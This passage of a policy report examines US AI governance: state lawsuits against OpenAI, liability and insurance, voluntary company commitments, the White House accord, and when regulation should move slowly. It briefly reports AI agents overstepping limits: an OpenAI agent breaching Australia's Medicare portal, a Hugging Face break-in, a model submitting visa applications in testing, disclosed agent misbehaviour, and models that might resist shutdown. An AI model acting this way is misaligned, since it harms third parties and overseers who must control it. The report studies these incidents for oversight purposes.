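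OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It conceded that no system is perfect and offered to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The offer is convenient for a defendant, but lawsuits do have this limit, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic.

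The states are using a method that worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children, and in August 2026 it agreed to a settlement that could cost it up to $18 billion. New Mexico sued separately and won $375 million from a jury, and a judge added $567 million. Meta's cases also suggest how OpenAI will defend itself. Platformer expects the company to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections.

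### How long the cases take

| Case | Harm | Suit | Progress since the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Most claims survived after 7 months, settlement after 15 |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | Court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers after 11 months |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Over several years | December 2023 | Jury verdict after 27 months, further relief after 32 |
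| Florida v. OpenAI | Continuing | June 2026 | Federal judge returned it to state court after 3 months |
| Alleged stalker's ChatGPT account | Continuing | April 2026 | Emergency order within about a week |

Garcia's case ended 23 months after her son's death, less than half the four years that an important federal rule took on average in GAO's sample. But a settlement does not bind other companies, and a body of rulings they could rely on takes longer to develop. Federal courts combined the suits over social media and young people into one proceeding in 2022, and Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reported that the first trial was set for June 2026. That wait is about as long as a major rulemaking. Courts also usually get involved only after someone has been hurt, while an agency can start writing a rule before then.

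Court procedure also takes time. The judge who joined the ChatGPT cases paused them until a trial judge could take over, and Florida spent the first three months of its suit disputing which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any jury in the coordinated cases will judge a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. A verdict could still matter for newer models if they share its design choices, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

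Courts can be much faster when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to stop OpenAI from restoring the account of an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week after she sued, the judge ordered the account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only kept it suspended.

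### Harms that courts handle badly

Some harms are spread so thinly that no individual has a reason to sue. The eight states allege that ChatGPT damages users' critical thinking, but a single user could hardly prove how much reasoning ability they had lost or what it was worth. A state can partly solve this problem by suing on behalf of everyone, but a jury still has no good way to put a price on the damage.

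Courts also struggle with harm that has not happened yet. Uthmeier's motion cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of models misbehaving. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of those examined so far had caused no known real-world harm. A regulator could demand reports on all of them, but a private plaintiff usually has to show an injury. Judges can forbid future conduct, but they generally want proof that serious harm is likely and imminent. For self-improving models, judges would have to decide a question that AI researchers dispute.

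When an AI agent causes damage, a court has to decide who is responsible. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that, under the main anti-hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, accesses a computer. Techdirt pointed out that the ruling does not settle which person.

The largest harms may exceed what a company can pay. If a precaution would prevent an accident that has probability p, causes damage L, and involves a company that can pay at most W, the precaution saves the company only

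expected liability = p × (the smaller of L and W)

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $100 million. A precaution costing $500 million would be worth it for society but would lose the company money.

### Insurance, strict liability and damages for near misses

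Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed several remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The most original is to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. In the example above, the company faces no liability for $900 million of the expected damage. If the same carelessness also had a one-in-ten chance of causing such a small accident, an extra $9 billion in damages after each one would add the missing $900 million of expected liability. The company could pay $9 billion, and the precaution would now be worth buying.

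The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of event Weil has in mind. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, and the jury could add an amount reflecting what the same failure might have done to a hospital or a power grid. But the jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. The Supreme Court has also limited such awards, holding in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A statute might fare better if it set out the formula in advance, because part of the Court's concern was fair notice. Even then, companies would have a strong reason to hide small accidents, which would undermine the reporting laws.

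Weil also wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under negligence, a plaintiff has to point to a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. If nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victims would bear the loss. Strict liability puts the loss on the company, which knows most about the model and can decide whether to release it. The objection is that developers would pay for accidents they could not have prevented, while much of the benefit of their models goes to other people, so they might hold back useful models. Judges may also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous when more than a billion people use its products. The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, is a more limited step.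 It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of companies that cannot pay damages. A developer would need cover before releasing a dangerous model, and the insurer, with its own money at stake, could inspect the developer's safety measures and raise the premium each year without a comment period. Insurers are poorly placed to do this now because they have almost no record of large AI losses on which to base prices. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that interest in clauses excluding AI risks from policies was growing. No insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since the 1950s, but Congress also had to limit their liability and make all the reactor owners share the cost of a large accident.

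Judges could adopt strict liability case by case without legislation, but compulsory insurance needs a statute. A state could pass one, though a federal version would face the Senate's sixty-vote threshold, like every other AI bill.

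## What do AI companies do when no binding rule exists?

Congress has not required AI developers to carry insurance or test their models. Where California's and the EU's rules do not apply, most of what developers do for safety is based on voluntary commitments. Companies set out some of these in their own policies and made others to the White House.

### The 2023 commitments and company frameworks

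In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included having staff and outsiders look for dangers in a model before release, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 (Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2023).

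Companies also began to publish safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards if tests find a dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised several governments that they would publish such a framework. Each company still sets its own threshold for adding safeguards, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework.

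### The order of 2 June 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have set a mandatory 90-day review before release and given officials formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. He feared it "could dull America's edge". The order he signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and made it optional. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days and by about three-quarters in 90, so the longer review would have put American developers noticeably behind foreign rivals who did not have to wait.

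Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the tests for this are classified, while the EU publishes its criteria. Secrecy makes the tests harder to cheat, but it also means a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

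The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, in a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. But ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic, and after that a developer who declined an optional review had to consider what else officials might do.

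### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, one senator's objection blocked the AI Safety Board bill. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the signatories.

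The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
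3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The arrangement lets bad news reach directors who can overrule the managers launching the product. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI staff had raised security worries months before the Hugging Face break-in and had gone unheeded, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A board committee might have heard these worries. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a report to the government or the public.

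The accord sets no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". The accord includes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but nobody has committed to a date for doing so. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), which quotes that line, also reports that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps.

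The FTC or a state can still bring a consumer protection suit against an AI company that breaks a promise, like those that eight states have filed against OpenAI. But when Trump listed the agencies that would catch wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

The accord also had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By the end of December, each company should have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines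 is also a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026).

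The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the deadline is 12 February 2027. If METR's trend holds, AI time horizons will have roughly doubled by then. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

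The task force's first action concerned Anthropic, one of whose models had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael is to build a system through which companies can warn the government early about hacks and similar failures (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning gave no deadline for notification and no penalty for missing it.

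Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organisation writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. The administration had considered a similar body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Clayton knows that model well because he chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

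### Have the companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the most systematic check so far of the 2023 commitments. It scores what 16 companies had disclosed against a detailed guide covering all eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

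Wang and colleagues could count only public evidence, so a company with excellent security for its model weights but no published description of it got the same zero as a company with no security. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' promises than that the companies broke them. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

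Changes to safety frameworks are easier to track because the companies publish each version. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, but it faced no penalty.

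Anthropic's case is the most informative because it had made the strongest promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous level of biological knowledge. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pause. According to Time, the company reasoned that pausing would not help if competitors continued. The new policy added a requirement to publish regular risk reports.

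Companies have also taken additional precautions without a law requiring them. Google DeepMind widened its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might resist being shut down. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. But outsiders cannot predict when companies will act this way, because a company can revise its own rules as soon as they become expensive to follow.

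No external audit under the accord had finished by early December. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which the company redacted before publication, gives some idea of what such an audit might look like. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from strict rules on who may do the work, but that does not invalidate her question.

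An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report less honestly when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles, but the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Large auditing firms have more reputation to lose than the Gujarat auditors did, so the gap between reported and actual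 results might be smaller.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

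A three-month silence is hard to reconcile with a promise to share information about risks. Part of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed, which would suggest poor monitoring rather than concealment. In either case, the organisation running the portal, which most needed to know, could not look for damage or fix the vulnerability. American state reporting laws would not have helped much, since those reports go to state officials and not to a victim abroad.

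OpenAI has also disclosed more than the law requires. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers learned what to look for from these cases, and much of the public debate in autumn 2026 depended on them. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

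The number of unpublished incidents cannot be determined from the published ones. If the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit are roughly comparable to the published incidents, the public has seen about a quarter of them. A company that chooses which incidents to publish also chooses when to publish them. To know whether incidents are becoming more common, a regulator needs prompt reports of all of them.

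Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits. OpenAI itself announced the break-in at Hugging Face, which California and eight other states now cite in their suits. Aviation addressed this problem in 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days usually escape a penalty, and NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the report. Crimes and accidents are excluded. Michael's reporting system could offer AI companies similar protection for near misses, though it should probably exclude anything as serious as the Medicare breach.

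### Why promises weaken

The companies' case for policing themselves is that they know the most, can act the fastest and already have access to the models. Trump made the first point after the September meeting, saying that the models are so complex that outsiders have a hard time getting into them. Huang argued that the industry was also building technology to make AI safer, and he saw "no conflict" between safety and innovation. The companies can act faster than regulators. The executives publicly called for a slowdown on 14 September and signed the accord 15 days later, whereas an important federal rule takes years. A company can also change a safeguard overnight when it finds a new danger, while an agency that had written the old safeguard into a rule could not.

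Critics reply that a promise is weakest when it costs the most to keep. Suppose a further round of testing would delay a launch by a month and cost a developer $300 million in sales. If outsiders would discover a skipped test one time in four, skipping it pays unless

penalty > gain ÷ chance of discovery = $300 million ÷ 0.25 = $1.2 billion

The accord has no penalty for breaking it. Reputation, lawsuits and fear of an accident still give developers some reason to comply, and that reason may be strong for a company whose founders worry about AI. But competition weakens these incentives. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision both cited rivals' behaviour as a reason to loosen safety commitments, and companies that agreed to slow down together would risk an antitrust case.

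Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same report notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who would decide whether to act against OpenAI. The donation does not show that OpenAI received any favour in return, but it is a reason to doubt a scheme that only the White House can enforce.

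### Chemicals, reactors and stockbrokers

Other industries have tried self-regulation for decades, with very different results.

| Scheme | Who joins | Who checks | What a failing member faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the chemical trade association | The company itself | In practice, nothing |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Every operator of a US power reactor | Visiting teams of engineers | A bad rating seen by fellow chief executives, dearer insurance, a stern regulator |
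| FINRA | Almost every US stockbroking firm, by law | FINRA's examiners, supervised by the SEC | Fines, suspension or a ban |
| White House accord | Companies that choose to sign | Internal team and an auditor the company hires | No set penalty |

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and other subjects. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside the scheme. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a careless company can join and benefit from the scheme's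 reputation without changing its practices.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants in the scheme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it, but had far fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, the accord would work better against theft of model weights, which hurts the developer, than against an agent that breaks into somebody else's portal.

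Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO engineers and experts from other plants spends weeks inspecting each plant. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating, and chief executives see how they compare with their peers. The industry's insurer charges more for badly rated plants. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the 2000s, although government regulation also tightened over that period and accounts for some of the decline.

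At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's private pressure worked because a public agency could shut the plant down. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the utility's board, and the top executives left. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), which tells the story, takes its title from the industry's belief that one more accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country.

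One AI developer's failure can harm the others to some degree, as the reaction to OpenAI's break-in showed. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and a detailed safety inspection by a rival's engineers would expose trade secrets. Most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a nuclear plant. The AI industry's body, the Frontier Model Forum, shares good practice but does not inspect or punish anyone.

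Stockbrokers compete too, but the law binds almost all of them to a common regulator. Brokers organised their own regulator under a 1938 statute, and today almost no firm can deal with the public without belonging to FINRA, so a broker can't escape a strict rule by leaving. FINRA can fine or expel members, but the SEC must approve its rules, and members can appeal to the SEC. In the 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was captured by its members and failed to stop dealers on the Nasdaq market from keeping their margins artificially wide. The correction came from outside the NASD. Two finance professors spotted the pattern in price data in 1994, and in 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and made it spend $100 million on better policing.

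Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the history of finance that private regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A private AI regulator with real powers would also need a statute. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, so a private AI regulator could not ban a developer on its own authority. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, proposes building on the safety systems that companies already have, with independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator under White House control. That would protect the standards from a change of president, but the proposal does not settle who would make developers follow them.

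### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and license regulators that can show they have methods for achieving it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for customers and could invest in better tests. The government would focus on checking the regulators, and could withdraw the licence of any that let dangerous models through.

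This would reduce several of the delays an ordinary agency faces. A private regulator could change its tests in a week without a comment period and pay the salaries that AI experts command. The government would still have to define the result, license the regulators and make membership compulsory, but only once. A compulsory regulator with the power to block a release would be stricter than anything Clark's company faces in most of the United States, though readers might suspect that the proposal suits the company, since it would be among those regulated.

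The main danger is that private regulators compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of revoking a regulator's licence to prevent this. The threat works only if officials can identify lax regulators before a disaster. To do that, they would need much of the technical staff the scheme was meant to save them from hiring.

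The small number of customers is another weakness. Six companies signed the accord, so a private regulator might get most of its income from one or two of them and be reluctant to offend either. Officials could assign a regulator to each developer, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. That would give regulators less reason to please developers, but it would also remove most of the competition that was supposed to make them inventive.

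## Is it sometimes better to regulate slowly?

Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators partly because these could act faster than an agency. But acting faster helps only if somebody knows what to do, and a government that regulates a technology before understanding it may just make its mistakes sooner.

### The case for delay

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems if they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that a product is harmless. He would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology in advance. He accepts that precaution is sometimes right, provided that someone has weighed its benefits and drawbacks. He and his critics therefore disagree largely about how much evidence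 of danger is needed to justify restrictions.

Early rules rest on poor information, which is one reason to wait. The internet developed in the United States without a licensing system, and nobody in 1995 could have written sensible rules for services that did not yet exist. The AI compute thresholds of 2023 had the same problem. More information arrives with time. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) says the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk shifted markedly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock also calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but opposes it as written because it overrides state laws. If the bills are improving, Congress gained something by not passing an earlier one.

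Early rules can also protect established companies. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony to a House hearing in September 2025. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 25% from one earning $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did with its heaviest duties. The first companies to succeed may also lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that newcomers then copy that approach to avoid trouble, and nobody finds out whether another would have worked better.

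A mistaken rule is hard to remove. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated. Some of those rules presumably still work well, so the figure overstates the problem. But even an expiry date may not help. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, to expire in 2005, then extended them several times.

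The American founders had a more general reason to make lawmaking difficult. In *Federalist* No. 62, published in 1788, James Madison warned against the "facility and excess of law-making", arguing that no prudent merchant would risk money on a new trade if the law might ban it before he could carry out his plans. Alexander Hamilton argued in No. 73 that the benefit of stopping bad laws would outweigh the loss of a few good ones. Because the House, the Senate and the president answer to different voters at different times, a brief panic or a narrow majority seldom controls all three.

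Veto points can also protect people who want strict AI rules. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws passed the House by one vote in 2025, and the Senate removed it. If Congress had only one chamber, the ban might be law today.

### The reply

Madison's argument works best if blocking a law leaves the country roughly as it was. When Congress blocks an AI law, the technology still changes, and some of the changes are permanent. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they have spread, or an attack method once attackers have learned it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this with a pandemic. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve little by the time the evidence is complete. Strong measures can therefore become less useful as the evidence for them improves,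 a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma.

The industry is also growing more powerful. Callander describes regulation as a race in which officials try to learn what rule is needed before companies are strong enough to block it. He notes that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 1,552 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. A lobbyist with two clients counts twice in those totals, and many of the clients were not AI developers.

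Callander proposes giving an agency authority over AI early, before anyone knows the right rules. The Senate's sixty-vote threshold would then make it hard for the industry to get the agency abolished. His argument predates *Slaughter*, however. The filibuster can still help prevent repeal of the agency's statute, but it cannot stop the president from dismissing commissioners.

A stalled Congress also leaves decisions to the president. The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic came without a vote, a comment period or published reasons. The founders divided power partly so that no one person could both make a rule and enforce it, and gridlock in Congress can undermine that division. Their argument also doesn't justify every obstacle in today's Senate. The Constitution doesn't mention the filibuster, and Hamilton objected in *Federalist* No. 22 to supermajority rules that let a minority overrule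 the majority. A defender of the separation of powers could support abolishing the sixty-vote rule while keeping the two chambers and the presidential veto.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, gave economists a way to work out when delay is worthwhile, using the example of land development. A forest left standing this year can still be cleared for farmland next year, but a cleared forest is hard to restore. Someone who waits keeps both choices and may learn which is better.

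The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example. If the forest turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, then keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it next year is worth 140. If not, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it next year is still worth 140. Suppose that both outcomes are equally likely, and that clearing the forest today is worth 200 because farming starts a year sooner. A planner who must commit today would clear it, since keeping it for good is worth only 190 on average. A planner who can wait for the facts would get 320 or 140, an average of 230. The value of waiting is the difference:

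value of waiting = average result of waiting − best average result of committing today = 230 − 200 = 30

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves in the general case that a planner deciding whether to clear a forest is never worse off for having the option to wait. But the option has no value if the planner learns nothing while waiting, and the planner should still clear the forest immediately if the losses from delay are large enough.

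Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory cannot get all its money back if prices fall, so by building now it gives up the chance to wait and see whether they do. It should therefore build only if the factory is worth clearly more than it costs. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that for reasonable assumptions a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

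A rule resembles the factory because companies can't recover what they spend on complying with it. The harm that the rule would prevent resembles the cleared forest. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the two pull in opposite directions. The costs of a rule favour waiting, and permanent damage favours acting. In the simplest version of his model, where pollution builds up gradually, officials should act only when

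benefit of the rule = cost of the rule × γ/(γ − 1)

Here γ is a number above one that falls as the future becomes more uncertain. If γ is 2, the benefit must be twice the cost. The formula suits slow damage better than a sudden disaster, which could strike while officials are still waiting for the benefit to reach that level.

### A worked example

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new AI ability is seriously dangerous, and they will know for certain after a year. A rule would remove the danger and cost society 10 units once it takes effect. If the danger is serious, each year without a rule brings a 15% chance of a single loss of 100 units. For simplicity, assume that officials adopt the rule even if the loss has already happened, and that a cost next year counts as much as a cost today.

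Take first a government that can issue the rule at once. Acting now costs 10. If it waits a year, it needs the rule only if the danger proves serious, so the average cost is

0.2 × (0.15 × 100 + 10) = 5

Waiting is better, because four times out of five it saves the whole cost of the rule.

Now suppose that the rule takes four years, about the average for GAO's 16 rules. If officials start now and drop the rule when the danger proves minor, the average cost is

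0.2 × (100 × (1 − 0.85^4) + 10) ≈ 11.6

If they wait a year before starting, the public is exposed for five years instead of four:

0.2 × (100 × (1 − 0.85^5) + 10) ≈ 13.1

A slow government should therefore start early, because drafting does not commit it to anything and it can learn while it drafts. Waiting is better for a government that can act quickly once it knows the facts. Even if a slow government starts at once, it loses more than twice as much as a quick one that waits.

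Research on companies supports the same conclusion. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* finds that uncertainty discourages investment in projects that finish quickly, but some uncertainty can encourage investment in projects that take long enough. A company that waits for good news before starting a long project will have nothing to sell from it for years.

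### How the answer changes

The numbers are invented, so what matters is which of them change the decision. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | Quick government acts now | Quick government waits a year | Slow government starts now | Slow government starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Probability of serious danger is 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 32.8 |
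| The loss would be 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 97.6 | 113.3 |
| Officials learn nothing and adopt the rule anyway | 10 | 13 | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Yearly chance of loss starts at 5% and doubles each year | 10 | 3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Drafting costs an extra 3 at the start | 13 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 13.7 |

A quick government should act at once if the danger is likely enough, the potential loss is large enough, or waiting would teach it little. Waiting would still give a quick government a slightly lower expected loss, 9.7, if the facts took three years to arrive, but not if they took four.

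The row where the danger grows over time may be the closest match to AI. A quick government then has even more reason to wait, because the first year is fairly safe. For a slow government, the loss from starting a year late rises from 1.6 to 6.6, because the extra year comes at the end, when the danger is greatest.

The cost of drafting is the only reason for a slow government to wait. It should wait if the first year of drafting costs more than about 2, a fifth of the cost of the rule. For a rule that costs the economy $100 million, that is about $20 million, which would pay for a large team. But drafting could cost more than salaries, because experts who draft this rule cannot work on another, and a published proposal may scare off investors even if the agency later drops it. Starting now also makes sense only if the agency is willing to drop the rule. If officials always finished what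 they started, starting now would cost 19.6.

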